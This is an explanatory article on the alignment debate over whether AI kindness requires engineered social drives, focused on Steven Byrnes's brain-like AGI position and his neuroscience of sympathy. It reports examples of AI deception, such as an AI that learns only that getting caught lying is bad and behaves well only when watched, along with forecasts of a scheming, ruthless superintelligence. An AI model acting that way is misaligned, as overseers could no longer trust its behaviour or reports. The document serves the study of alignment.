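# Does kindness in AI require engineered social drives? The brain-like AGI position

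## What is the dispute over niceness in AI about?

AI alignment is the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Most humans are nice to at least some degree, meaning that they care about other people, but alignment researchers disagree about where this niceness comes from. They therefore also disagree about whether a future AI, perhaps one far more capable than any person, would develop it too, and what its developers would need to do to make that happen.

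The debate began in October 2022, when Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI, published *Niceness is unnatural*. *Niceness is unnatural* opens with a hope that Soares had met in other researchers but did not share. They reason that developers grow a superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything) through training rather than writing it by hand. If training puts a young AI among other agents with wishes of their own, rewards it for playing nicely with them and penalises it for crossing them, there may be only a limited number of ways for a mind to do well. A common one may be to adopt respect for others' wishes as a goal of its own, roughly as people do. On this view, developers who aimed for that result would improve the odds.

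Humans provide some evidence for the hope. If indifference to others were more advantageous than caring, sociopaths should have out-reproduced everyone else by now, and they have not. People are fairly good at spotting cheats and partners who want the deal but care nothing for them, so such partners do worse. An AI that had picked up the same sort of caring might not share human tastes in art or humour, but on the hopeful view that would matter little, so long as it worked with people and left them ample room to live as they liked.

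Soares tentatively attributed this hope to Divia Eden, John Wentworth and the advocates of shard theory. He called it an amalgam, so perhaps no one person holds all of it. He thought it was wrong, mainly because human niceness depends on so many details of human ancestry and brains.

Pessimists such as Soares think human-style niceness is too contingent for developers to count on reproducing it in a machine. Shard theorists think training can instil care for others without any special project to engineer it. They see values as many separate influences on decisions, each formed by past rewards and triggered by its own circumstances. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera foundation, thinks human kindness comes from innate reward circuitry, and that a brain-like AI with nothing equivalent would be indifferent to people. He thinks developers could in principle work out how the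 circuitry operates and build an adapted version.

Byrnes's view falls between the other two only on niceness, and his general forecast is grim. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he counts himself among those who find even a 50 per cent chance of human survival far too optimistic if AI development continues.

### What counts as niceness

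Niceness, or kindness, means caring about others' welfare and wishes for their own sake. It is hard to check from outside because it depends on motive.

Take two clerks in a shop. Both hand back the right change, day after day, under the owner's camera. The first clerk does it because of the camera. The second would do it anyway, because he does not want customers to go home short. As long as the camera works, the owner cannot tell the two apart by checking the till, however often she checks. She finds out on the day the camera breaks, if she finds out at all. (A clerk might also stay honest unwatched out of habit, or pride in the job. What makes the second clerk nice, on this definition, is that the customer's loss itself bothers him.)

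Polite behaviour is therefore weak evidence of niceness, since both clerks are polite. Soares argued that AI poses the same problem, because developers can reward nice behaviour in training and the AI may learn to produce it without holding the values behind it. In an example from Byrnes that matches the first clerk, a developer tries to teach an AI that lying is bad, but the AI learns that getting caught lying is bad.

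Self-interested cooperation is harder to tell from real kindness. The first clerk may deal fairly with regular customers even when no camera is running, because regulars come back. Whole markets run on this sort of calculation, and the benefits are real. But the fairness lasts only while it serves the clerk's interests, and a tourist on the last day of her holiday may be cheated. Soares listed several ways to win trust that require no caring at all. An agent can build up a record of honesty, or be "cognitively legible", meaning that others can look into its thinking and see that it intends to keep the bargain. It can even merge with a potential ally. Any of these could have given human ancestors some of the benefits that kindness did. The difference between caring and self-interest matters most for an AI that has grown much stronger than the people around it, since such an AI might have little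 left to gain from their trust.

Obedience is also different from kindness. If the owner tells her staff to overcharge the elderly, an obedient clerk will do it, while a kind one will balk. An AI developer could aim at either trait. A perfectly obedient AI might be safe without being nice if well-intentioned people control it, while a nice AI might refuse an order. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes and his host discussed the difference between "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI". Roughly, the first keeps to what its makers want, and the second has something like human social instincts. The argument over niceness is mostly about social-instinct AGI.

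### Rewards, values and plans

Much of the argument uses terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system tries things, receives a score for what happens, and adjusts itself to score better. The example of a small child and a hot stove is enough to introduce the main terms.

A child who burns her hand on a stove doesn't need to be taught that burns are bad, because she was born with a nervous system that treats them that way. A learning system's reward function is the part that scores what happens as good or bad, and so shapes what the system comes to want. According to Byrnes, the genome sets this function in people, scoring pain as bad and eating when hungry as good.

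The next day the child shrinks from the stove before she touches it. No burn has triggered her reward function this time, but her learned value for the stove has changed. A learned value is an estimate, based on experience, of how good or bad something is likely to turn out. In the simplest textbook version, the learner compares what happened with what it expected and moves its estimate part of the way towards the result. Suppose a burn scores minus 10, the child's initial estimate is zero, and she closes half the gap each time. Her estimate for the stove is minus 5 after one burn and minus 7.5 after a second. Her genome made burns painful but specified nothing about stoves, so she had to learn from experience to connect the stove with pain.

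The child now wants a biscuit tin that is on a shelf behind the stove. She pictures leaning across the hot ring, dislikes the idea, and drops it. Then she pictures dragging a chair round to the other side, likes that better, and goes to fetch the chair. She is planning. She uses what she knows of how the world works to imagine actions, and judges them by her learned values before she moves. Engineers call a system that does this model-based, the model being its internal picture of the world. In the introduction to his *Valence series*, Byrnes describes human thought in much the same way. A thought that feels appealing persists and may lead to action, while one that feels aversive gives way to another, partly random, thought. He calls the degree of appeal the thought's valence.

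Niceness fits into this picture at a point that is easy to state. When the child hits her brother and he cries, her own skin registers no burn. Yet most children come, in time, to dislike making others cry. One possibility is that the human reward function contains entries specifically about other people, so that another's distress can itself count against, somewhat as pain does. Byrnes calls such entries innate social drives. Another is that the child builds her concern for her brother out of more general rewards, such as comfort, company and her parents' approval, by the same kind of learning that taught her about the stove. (Whether approval is itself a general reward or already a social one is part of the quarrel.)

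No party denies that learning shapes much of what people want. *Value Internalization* (2024), a paper on how people and machines might learn from social reward, gives the example of spicy food, which causes physical pain to people in some places, while people in others find a dish without spice tasteless. Cultures have differed so much in what people enjoy and pursue that learning must account for a substantial part of it, though the same paper grants that such learning needs some innate motivation to start from. Byrnes's claim is about that starting point. In the 2026 announcement of his revised introductory series, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he writes that all human desires come "directly or indirectly" from the reward function, including the desires for compassion and justice. The word "indirectly" allows for a learned taste for chillies, and for most of what people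 learn to want from one another, but not for a kindness that has no innate root.

### Evolution and a single lifetime

Two different processes shaped the adult human, and both can be compared to training an AI. Evolution changed the human genome over many generations, as people with some traits left more descendants than people without them. Within-lifetime learning is the learning one brain does between birth and death.

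Evolution and learning within a lifetime run at very different speeds. Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, gives a rough calculation in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay on whether human history gives reason to expect a sudden break in AI development. If a brain makes just two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation. Over the same 20 years, evolution slightly shifts the balance of traits in the population. Through culture, people also pass some of what they have learned directly to their children, which evolution by itself cannot do.

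An analogy with AI training comes out differently depending on which process a writer has in mind.

| In AI training | If evolution is the comparison | If a single lifetime is the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The training process | Natural selection over many generations | One brain's learning from birth onwards |
| What training rewards | Leaving descendants | Innate rewards, such as food when hungry |
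| The goals that result | The drives and values typical of humans | The values of one grown person |

Pessimists rely heavily on a comparison between AI training and evolution. Selection favoured genes that spread, but people don't try to spread their genes, and they regularly trade reproduction off against other things they want. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* treats this as uncontroversial. It also argues, while acknowledging that this is more debatable, that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness. Shard theorists think this is the wrong comparison because an AI's training resembles a person's upbringing more than the history of a species, and upbringings quite often produce people who care about others.

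In 2022 the two sides partly talked past each other. Soares first explained human niceness through evolution, arguing that nicer ancestors had larger families, and later in the same essay discussed how individual brains come to feel empathy. Byrnes objected that neither shard theory nor the other hopeful proposals involved breeding nice AIs through a blind, evolution-like search, which he also thought was a bad idea. He pointed out that when shard theorists talk about humans, they mean learning within a lifetime. This objection limits what Soares's evolutionary points can show, but it doesn't refute his whole case, because his points about empathy also apply to learning.

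In Byrnes's account, evolution supplied the reward function that guides learning over a lifetime. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk, explains that evolution could not simply reward survival or reproduction, because those results come too late to teach a young animal anything. Evolution instead supplied intermediate rewards for warmth, food, play, exploration and, Byrnes believes, certain things about other people. The essay locates these innate signals in an evolved part of the brain that steers a second part, which learns. In a machine built along the same lines, programmers would supply the reward function.

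### Brain-like AGI and language models

That machine is what Byrnes calls brain-like AGI. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, and Byrnes declines to draw an exact line. But the kind he worries about could write a business plan, found the company and grow it over some years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human stepping in. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that learns and plans on the same principles as the human brain. For safety purposes, Byrnes treats it as a model-based reinforcement learning system, like the child with the biscuit tin, and one that keeps learning for as long as it runs.

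Such a system would have what he calls a "reward function slot" in its source code, where its programmers could put anything they liked. He expects that the wrong contents would make the AI callously indifferent to whether people live or die. He says nobody yet knows the right contents or the training environment that should go with them.

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, instead starts with pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. When it runs, it outputs the kind of text it has learned to predict. Byrnes calls this imitative learning, and he denies that people do it in the same sense. In a language model, a simple mechanical step turns predictions into output. People have no such step between expecting the sounds a friend is about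 to make and sending the muscles of the larynx the commands needed to speak.

A language model that comforts an unhappy user learned to do so partly by imitating text in which people comforted one another. A brain-like AGI would not start out with kind behavior learned this way. It might read the same text and learn exactly how kind people behave, but whether it cared would depend on its reward function and its experience. The contrast is less clear in practice, because developers now follow pretraining with a good deal of reinforcement learning. Byrnes maintains that language models still get nearly all their abilities from imitation, but at least one reader of his 2026 essay told him that the growing share of reinforcement learning should make him less sure.

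Brain-like AGI does not exist. Byrnes expects a superintelligent version in 5 to 25 years, but says it might come earlier or later than that. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think about the future as though language models will lead all the way to superintelligence, whereas he expects a different kind of AI to get there. The Asterisk essay concedes that if the majority is right and language models reach general intelligence without becoming more like brains, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

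## What exactly does the intermediate position claim?

Byrnes's view of niceness consists of three claims:

1. Human kindness depends on innate social drives.
2. A brain-like AGI with nothing that does the work of those drives would not be nice.
3. People could discover how the drives work and build adapted versions of them.

The intermediate position consists of three claims, one about people, one about machines and one about engineering. None follows from the other two, so refuting one may not refute the others.

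### How the claims come apart

Someone who accepts the claim about people can still think machines might become kind in another way. Byrnes accepts one such case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where he writes that an AI that learns by imitation is not ruthless by default, because the humans it imitates are not ruthless. His claim about machines therefore covers only AI that learns and plans as a brain does.

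One could also accept the claim about machines and reject the one about people. Suppose psychologists showed that children develop kindness from general rewards, such as warmth and food, during the long years when they are small and depend on adults. Human kindness would then need no special drives. But a brain-like AGI might never be small or dependent, so it could still turn out indifferent. Its developers would have to find a substitute for childhood rather than for the drives.

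Soares comes close to accepting both of these claims but doubts that the engineering would work. He thinks human empathy depends on quirks of the human brain, and he expects an AI that examines its own goals to lose whatever niceness it began with. A neuroscientist with no opinion about AI might also doubt the engineering, because the circuits could be too complicated for anyone to work out.

The engineering claim requires that there be some social drives to find, but not that kindness depend on them. One reader of Soares's 2022 essay, who had reviewed most of the posts on shard theory and broadly agreed with them, thought the engineering feasible. The reader granted that niceness would not happen by default but, like Byrnes, saw no need to repeat human evolution, because researchers can study the mind it produced. The accidents of human ancestry affect people today only through the design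 of their minds, so anyone who understood the design could ignore the accidents. This is a good answer to the worry that evolution would not produce the same result twice, but it doesn't help if the design is too complicated to understand.

Byrnes needs all three claims to justify his research. The project would be optional if the claim about machines were false, and futile if the engineering claim were. In 2022 he said he was spending 80 per cent of his time trying to understand the drives.

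### What would count against each claim

Adults whose social drives had never worked, but who cared about other people even when they had nothing to gain, would be strong evidence against the claim about people. So would a finding that callous people differ from others only in how their parents raised them. Evidence that neglect damages children would not be enough, because it shows only that social instincts can fail without the right experience. Byrnes agrees that upbringing matters, and cites feral children and Romanian orphanages. His formula, which he calls somewhat oversimplified, is that appropriate social instincts plus appropriate life experience produce an AGI with prosocial goals. He thinks people need both as well, so a critic would have to show that experience can make people care about others without the instincts.

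One of Byrnes's own examples suggests a test of the claim about machines. A developer called Alice wants an AGI to make her rich, so she rewards it for satisfying its curiosity and for every rise in her bank balance. Nothing in this reward function concerns anyone's welfare. Byrnes would be wrong if Alice's AGI, after growing up among kind people, reliably gave up profits to spare strangers harm, even when nobody was watching and it had nothing to gain. Researchers can't yet run this test on a brain-like AGI, but they could run it on smaller learners built on similar principles. A smaller learner's failure to act kindly would prove less, since it may not understand strangers well enough to care about them.

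Byrnes points to people who have raised wolves and chimpanzees in human families from birth, with affection and firm boundaries. Some of these attempts ended in terrible injuries, which shows that a loving home is not enough to make just any brain kind. But wolves and chimpanzees have social instincts of their own and differ from people in many other ways, including language, so these cases can't show that the lack of human drives was the cause.

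The engineering claim is the hardest to test because it is only about what people could do in principle. Fifty years of failure might just mean that the problem was hard. But the claim would be weaker if researchers found that the drives work only in a creature with a human body that grows up at human speed in a human family. Byrnes conceded in 2022 that, for all he knew, this was so. It would also be weaker if hundreds of small circuits each contributed a little to kindness, with no main ones to copy. Byrnes hopes that 20 per cent of the circuitry accounts for 80 per cent of human social intuitions and behaviour. He offers these figures, which nobody has measured, to illustrate what a realistic success might look like.

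Adapting the drives would also be harder if the good and bad ones were the same. Byrnes thinks the circuit behind compassion for friends is separate from the one behind schadenfreude (pleasure in another's misfortune) and picking fights, so developers could strengthen the first and weaken the second, possibly to zero. He expects side effects and warns that other helpful and harmful drives may be impossible to separate.

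### How much does kindness "require"?

The question of whether kind AI requires engineered social drives can mean at least three things. A kind AI might need the human drives themselves, drives that resemble them, or merely something that has the same effect.

Byrnes ruled out the first reading in his 2022 reply to Soares. He said that understanding the drives would be valuable partly because they would provide worked examples for a science that doesn't exist yet, one that would predict what an AGI would grow up to want, given its drives and training environment. He also considered the stronger proposal of putting exactly the same niceness-related drives into an AGI, built in exactly the same way, and declaring alignment solved. This seemed to him "almost definitely a very bad plan". One reason was Soares's point about empathy, which he accepted. Another was that the drives might depend on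 a human body and childhood.

Byrnes said that once researchers understood the drives, they would not have to copy them exactly. They could tailor them, or find "superficially-quite-different approaches" that led to a similar result. He tentatively included "alignment by default" among these approaches. This is the hope, associated with John Wentworth, that ordinary training will lead an AI to adopt human values because it would form a concept of them anyway. He said he was a bit hazy on the exact plan for shard theory.

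Byrnes's words therefore commit him only to the loosest reading, that a kind AI needs something with the same effect as social drives. But this might be true of any AI that is kind, however it was built. It is like saying that nobody stays warm in winter without a coat or something with the same effect, which could be a fire or a crowded room. If someone built a kind AI with no social drives, a defender of Byrnes could always reply that something else inside it must have had the same effect.

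The claim has content because it rules out Alice's recipe in advance. In that recipe, a reward function with no concern for people's welfare produces kindness if the AI has a good enough upbringing. Byrnes's introductory series quotes an argument against this by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Kindness is not sneezed into an AI by miraculous contagion from its programmers," Yudkowsky wrote. He argues that a human child becomes kinder in response to loving parents because evolution built the child to respond that way, and that an AI without that response would not become kinder if the same parents raised it.

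Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and a loving upbringing doesn't change that goal. The example is a little too easy, because this AI starts with a fixed goal. Shard theorists are interested in learners whose goals are still forming, and it is less obvious that a good upbringing would leave those unchanged. But Yudkowsky's argument shows that "raise it well" is an incomplete plan. Someone still has to explain why the learner would respond to good treatment by becoming kind, when it could instead learn to predict and exploit kind people.

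### What Byrnes and Cannell agreed on

Byrnes discussed this further in a 2022 exchange with Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, who expected AGI to be much more like a human mind than Byrnes did. Cannell thought that a few general motives explain most of what people do, mainly altruism, curiosity, and what he called empowerment, roughly a drive to gain influence over what happens next. In his view, a child who has learned how other people work naturally tries to influence them, which leads to the pursuit of status.

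Byrnes thought people had more social drives than this, including ones behind status-seeking, guilt and the sense of fairness. For example, he argued that people usually take revenge because they crave it, sometimes enough to sacrifice everything else they want, and not because they once worked out that a vengeful reputation is useful. Cannell replied that revenge was just planning while angry, but he granted that anger at injustice was innate. He also granted that altruism and empathy were partly innate, though he thought they relied heavily on a learned understanding of other minds.

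So Byrnes and Cannell were not far apart on kindness itself. They disagreed mainly about how many innate drives people have and how complicated those drives are, and Byrnes allowed that the top two or three might reproduce the most important parts of human social behaviour. If Cannell's simpler picture were right, the engineering would, if anything, be easier, since researchers would have fewer circuits to understand.

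Byrnes and Cannell also agreed that an AGI could be highly capable without human social instincts. Byrnes observed that sociopaths can be clever and good at difficult tasks. An AI meant to invent a better solar cell gains nothing from a sense of fairness, so developers who care only about solar cells have no reason to give it one. Byrnes took their common ground to be that an AGI could have some or all of the human social instincts, but only if its designers put them in. That would take research into how the instincts work and advocacy to persuade designers to use them. Cannell answered that they mostly agreed, though he saw little use for any of the instincts beyond empathy and altruism.

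Byrnes's answer to Cannell, "Only if the designers put them in," is compatible with his reply to Soares, though it sounds stricter. The answer to Cannell was about the human instincts specifically, which no one expects to appear in a machine by accident, while the reply to Soares covered anything that would lead to a similar result.

Byrnes and Cannell still differed on what to expect in practice. Cannell thought early AGIs would absorb human values from human data, and that their values would fall mostly within the wide range found among people. Byrnes thought an AGI could end up with a goal no human had ever held, particularly if its designers gave it a drive that humans don't have. He expected designers to want empathy in their machines but not to know how to build it in. He also worried that some would leave it out on purpose to see what happened.

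### Two paths to a safe AGI

In his introductory series, last revised in 2026, Byrnes treats controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI as two broad paths to safety and recommends that researchers work on both.

To build a controlled AGI, developers pick a goal and try to instil it. The goal could be as narrow as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, or as broad as making the world a better place. Their tools include interpretability (methods for examining what happens inside a trained system) and the choice of reward function.

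On the social-instinct path, researchers would work out the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and install the result in an AGI. Byrnes would leave out teenage rebellion and the lust for power, for instance. The developers wouldn't specify the AGI's particular goals. They would trust it because they understood the process that formed those goals, much as a mother may have good grounds to expect that her daughter will be a decent person even though she can't list what her daughter will want at thirty.

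The developers would have less evidence than the mother, who can look at how other people turned out. They could do the same if an AGI were like a human in every respect, but Byrnes is almost certain that it won't be. It is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, it will probably lack some human drives, and it might have ten times as many virtual neurons as could fit in a human skull. Developers would therefore need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which Byrnes calls a textbook that nobody has written yet.

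He is still somewhat more hopeful about this path than about control, because humans prove that social instincts can produce a mind that sometimes acts altruistically, while there is no example in nature of a controlled AGI. Developers could also combine the two paths, either by adding social instincts to a controlled AGI as a safeguard against surprises or by using control methods to debug an AGI with social instincts.

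The control path weakens "requires" in two ways. First, an AGI that only designs solar cells might be safe without caring about anyone. Second, some goals that developers could aim for on this path look a lot like kindness. Byrnes mentions, while admitting that it sounds stupid, that they could reward an AGI whenever it pays attention to a happy person in a video, so that it comes to want people to be happy. If that worked, the AGI would care about people without having human social instincts. But its concern would still come from a reward that its designers had deliberately tied to people, so Byrnes's objection to Alice's recipe would still stand.

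### Where Byrnes places himself in 2026

Byrnes believes people could build a kind AI, but he is not hopeful about the future. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, published in February 2026, he divides people who worry about AI into two camps, a division he admits is a caricature. The larger camp puts the chance that AI causes human extinction, if progress continues, at 5 to 50 per cent. Its members mostly see a ruthless superintelligence as an odd hypothetical, or as something that might result from a competitive race or from careless or malicious programmers. Byrnes belongs to the smaller, gloomier camp, which expects superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone makes a technical breakthrough.

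The introduction to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025) put Byrnes's probability of doom at 90 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the gloomier view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a collection of responses, Byrnes agreed with about nine-tenths of the book. He disputed some steps in the reasoning but thought there were more than enough grounds for the conclusions.

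Byrnes returned to the two camps in June in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026), where he contrasted Yudkowsky and Soares with almost everyone who works on or studies language models. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI development is heading straight for a scheming superintelligence that is not even slightly nice, because nobody knows how to avoid one. Some language-model researchers also worry a great deal about scheming, but as a group they worry at least as much about AI-assisted terrorism and dictatorship. Byrnes objects to parts of both positions. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence, arguing that careful thought about its properties gives good reasons to expect it to be misaligned and ruthless unless someone invents new alignment techniques.

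Byrnes's sympathy for the optimists concerns the AI that exists now. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) grants that they have a point when they observe that Claude, Anthropic's language model, seems basically nice. It also accepts the argument that scheming is the natural thing to expect without new technical ideas, but applies that argument much more to future AI than to today's. His sympathy for both sides therefore doesn't mean he thinks the odds of disaster are moderate.

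The engineering claim fits this forecast because Byrnes predicts ruthlessness only if no new techniques are found, and adapted social drives might be one of them. In February he wrote that evolution had gone out of its way to make humans non-ruthless, and that he hoped programmers would do the same, "but we need to figure out how". He was still working on this in July, when he published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

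Even if that research succeeded, it might come too late, or developers might ignore it. The introductory series adds that competition could push companies to replace generous social-instinct AGIs with selfish and ruthless ones. Byrnes also takes seriously the possibility that one careless or malicious developer could doom everyone, even if larger and better-funded groups already had safe AGIs. He hopes this is false and writes that he wouldn't know what to do if it were true.

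## How could innate drives make a person kind?

Byrnes took up neuroscience in 2019 and has since devoted much of his work to finding out how human social drives operate. He set out his first full hypothesis in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and developed it in two November 2025 essays, *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2*. Parts of the hypothesis rest on familiar anatomy, but nobody has yet found the circuit at its centre.

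### Why the genome can't point to a sad friend

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to where each gets its contents. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out more or less random and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies in advance. These circuits include the innate drives, so on this account the brain's reward function is in the Steering Subsystem.

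Hunger is a fairly simple innate drive. A small group of neurons in the hypothalamus becomes active when the body is short of food. These neurons produce the feeling of hunger and make getting food rewarding. They also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. The genome can build such a circuit because the hormones that signal a shortage of food are the same in everyone.

There is no hormone of that kind for a friend's sadness. Suppose Anna learns from a text message that her friend Ruth has failed an exam. To understand the message, she needs concepts of Ruth, exams and failure, which her cortex has built up over the years. Byrnes compares such knowledge to an enormous table of unlabelled entries, where pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with a certain confidence. The genome can't connect a drive to the entry for "Ruth is sad", because that entry didn't exist when Anna was born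 and has no label to identify it now.

Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of his introductory series that he revised in March 2025, he argues that Anna's brain can learn the connection only if something corrects it when it is wrong. For one part of her brain to learn which thoughts mean that a friend is sad, another part must already be able to tell, at least sometimes, that a friend is sad. Byrnes admits that the problem may have no solution, in which case he would have to abandon his view that the cortex learns everything from scratch.

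### How a crude detector can train a better one

A solution might resemble imprinting in geese. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on an object it sees and then follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings have also fixed on boots and boxes.

Byrnes proposes that a crude detector in the gosling's brainstem responds to anything vaguely mother-like. Each time it responds, a second circuit learns to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing. The learning stops when the critical period ends, but the second circuit keeps responding to that particular goose or boot. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and hasn't checked it closely against the research on geese, but it shows how a genome with no description of any individual goose could produce a gosling that follows its own mother.

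Byrnes thinks people have crude detectors too, for faces, voices, soft touch and the way humans walk. When one of them fires, it switches on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that roughly means Anna is thinking of a person. Learning circuits that he calls short-term predictors then learn which of her thoughts tend to go with this signal. After enough time with Ruth, the thought of Ruth can switch the signal on by itself, even when she is in another town. Fear of spiders works the same way on this account. Someone who has learned to fear spiders feels jittery when told one is behind him, even though he hasn't seen it.

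But the predictors need to learn from the right thoughts. If Anna is daydreaming about a singer when a spider runs across the floor, a predictor might link her fright to the singer. Byrnes thinks a reflex prevents this by turning her eyes and attention to the spider, so that she is thinking about it when the predictor learns. He also suggests that the predictor hardly learns while she is only imagining things. The Steering Subsystem would then have some control over what Anna attends to and when she learns from it.

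In *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (2009) writes that people first categorise someone as human, with a mind, and then sort them by how warm and competent they seem. This resembles Byrnes's person signal, but it doesn't show that a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem is responsible.

### A brief echo of another person's feeling

The person signal carries no information about how Ruth feels. Byrnes's explanation of where that information comes from starts with what Anna has learned about her own body.

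One of her predictors has learned to signal a cringe when she is punched in the stomach. When she sees a stranger get punched, the thought in her cortex partly overlaps with the thought of being punched herself, so the predictor sends a weak cringe signal to the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. For a fraction of a second, she involuntarily feels a faint version of what the other person seems to feel.

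Ordinary learning should remove this echo. Her own stomach is fine whenever somebody else is punched, so the correct value of the signal is zero. Suppose the signal starts at minus 4 and, as with the child and the stove, each experience closes half the gap. It falls to minus 2 after she sees one punch, to minus 1 after the next, and soon almost to zero.

Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this by briefly cutting Anna's attention to her own body when the person signal comes on. Normally, her sense of what she is feeling has to match the state of her body. Without that link, the concepts of feelings in her cortex settle into whatever fits the rest of her thoughts, which are about Ruth. If Ruth seems miserable, the concept of misery becomes active and triggers a predictor trained by Anna's own past miseries. The brain switches off learning in this predictor at the same time, so it never corrects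 the response as an error.

The same arrangement keeps Anna's feelings separate from other people's. Suppose Anna's boss bullies her. One predictor uses what Anna sees and learns to predict her own stress whenever the boss walks in. Another uses her concepts of feelings and responds only if the boss seems stressed. The Steering Subsystem can receive both signals at once.

Byrnes says that even "simulation" may overstate what happens, since Anna might only have learned to associate Ruth's face with misery. She doesn't have to imagine herself in Ruth's place, as people often do when they empathise in the everyday sense. The echo doesn't have to make her sympathetic either, because a rival's misery can also produce an echo, and she may enjoy that misery. The echo conveys only feelings. If Ruth is looking at a saxophone, no innate circuit can use that fact, because the genome specifies circuits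 for pain, pleasure and goosebumps but not for saxophones.

Beren Millidge, another writer on AI, argues that empathy needs no special evolved mechanism and arises as a brain learns to predict reward. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that resemble each other, such as tofu and feta.

### One circuit, four rewards

When the Steering Subsystem receives the person signal and the echo together, a simple circuit can detect that Anna is thinking of someone who seems pleased or displeased. In Byrnes's theory, another signal classes that person as a friend or an enemy, and so determines the effect on Anna. A friend's pleasure is rewarding to her and a friend's displeasure is a penalty, while the reverse is true for an enemy.

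Byrnes is vague about how the brain decides who is a friend. He suspects that many circuits contribute, and that one of them shifts a person towards "friend" when good things happen around them, such as when a stranger gives you a meal when you are hungry. Psychologists at USC Dornsife found a comparable effect when they linked another person's joy to a reward for volunteers. The volunteers came to care more about that person, and continued to after the rewards stopped.

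The last factor is arousal, the jolt of alertness that comes with something important. Anna might feel equally friendly towards her neighbour and her new manager, but the manager's mood affects her more because more is at stake. Byrnes treats arousal as a multiplier, which allows a rough formula:

reward = friend-or-enemy sign × arousal × perceived feeling

Byrnes gives no numbers, so the ones in the table are invented. The sign is plus 1 for a friend and minus 1 for an enemy, arousal runs from 0 to 1, and the perceived feeling runs from minus 10 to plus 10. Mark is Anna's rival at work.

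| What happens | Sign | Arousal | Perceived feeling | Anna's reward | Byrnes's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth breaks her wrist | +1 | 0.5 | −8 | −4 | Sympathy Reward |
| Ruth praises Anna's cooking | +1 | 0.8 | +5 | +4 | Approval Reward |
| Mark misses a promotion | −1 | 0.5 | −6 | +3 | Schadenfreude Reward |
| Mark fumes at Anna's joke about him | −1 | 0.9 | −5 | +4.5 | Provocation Reward |

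Two distinctions produce the four names. The first is whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and the second is whether that person is thinking about Anna at the time. Ruth's pain has nothing to do with Anna, but her pleasure in the meal does. (Byrnes uses "reward" for penalties as well, so Anna's minus 4 still counts as Sympathy Reward.)

The formula contains no term for whether the feeling is about Anna. Byrnes considers this one of the theory's attractions, because a single circuit can then make people both compassionate and eager for approval. When Ruth looks Anna in the eye or calls her name, Anna's person detectors fire strongly and her arousal jumps. Ruth is also most likely to be thinking about Anna at these moments. Many of Anna's strongest rewards therefore come when somebody is pleased with her in particular, so she learns to want this.

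This would also explain why a person can crave praise without being very compassionate, even though both traits come from the same circuit. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely to a voice across the room will get most of her social rewards when people look at her. She will learn to care more about what people think of her than about how they are doing.

The formula simplifies Byrnes's view in several ways. He thinks of friend and enemy as a scale, with strangers near zero and behaviour changing on either side of it. Very high arousal can also be unpleasant in itself, and he suspects it magnifies all good and bad feelings, not just social ones. Because the formula multiplies by arousal, a person whose arousal was close to zero would have all four rewards close to zero too, while hunger would be unaffected. Byrnes thinks this may be the root of sociopathy.

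### From repeated rewards to compassion

A burst of Sympathy Reward lasts only a moment, so to be a kind person, Anna also has to learn a lasting desire. When a reward arrives, the brain credits the thought that was active just before it, and that thought comes to seem good in itself.

Suppose four-year-old Anna sees Ruth fall over and cry. Anna's brain produces a penalty signal, and the idea of Ruth crying becomes a little more unpleasant to her. She hands Ruth a toy, Ruth cheers up, and the idea of cheering Ruth up becomes a little more appealing. After hundreds of episodes like this, with many children and adults, Anna wants her friends to be happy and can plan ways to make them happy, without thinking about her own reward signals. On Byrnes's account, this is how a person can come to care about others for their own sake, even though she learned to do so through her own rewards.

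The desire also has to last when Ruth is out of sight. Byrnes uses the fear of spiders to explain why this is difficult. If only the sight of a spider caused a penalty, a frightened person could shut his eyes and feel better, and he would soon learn that unseen spiders don't matter. Byrnes thinks brains avoid this because the learned predictors feed into the reward function. The belief that a spider is nearby causes a fresh penalty, and so does the belief that a distant friend is unhappy. Most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning don't work like this, because they can't get a reward merely by thinking.

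Byrnes believes that people's moral principles also come partly from Sympathy Reward. For example, he thinks it is a large part of why the idea that no creature should suffer feels right or wrong to someone who considers it.

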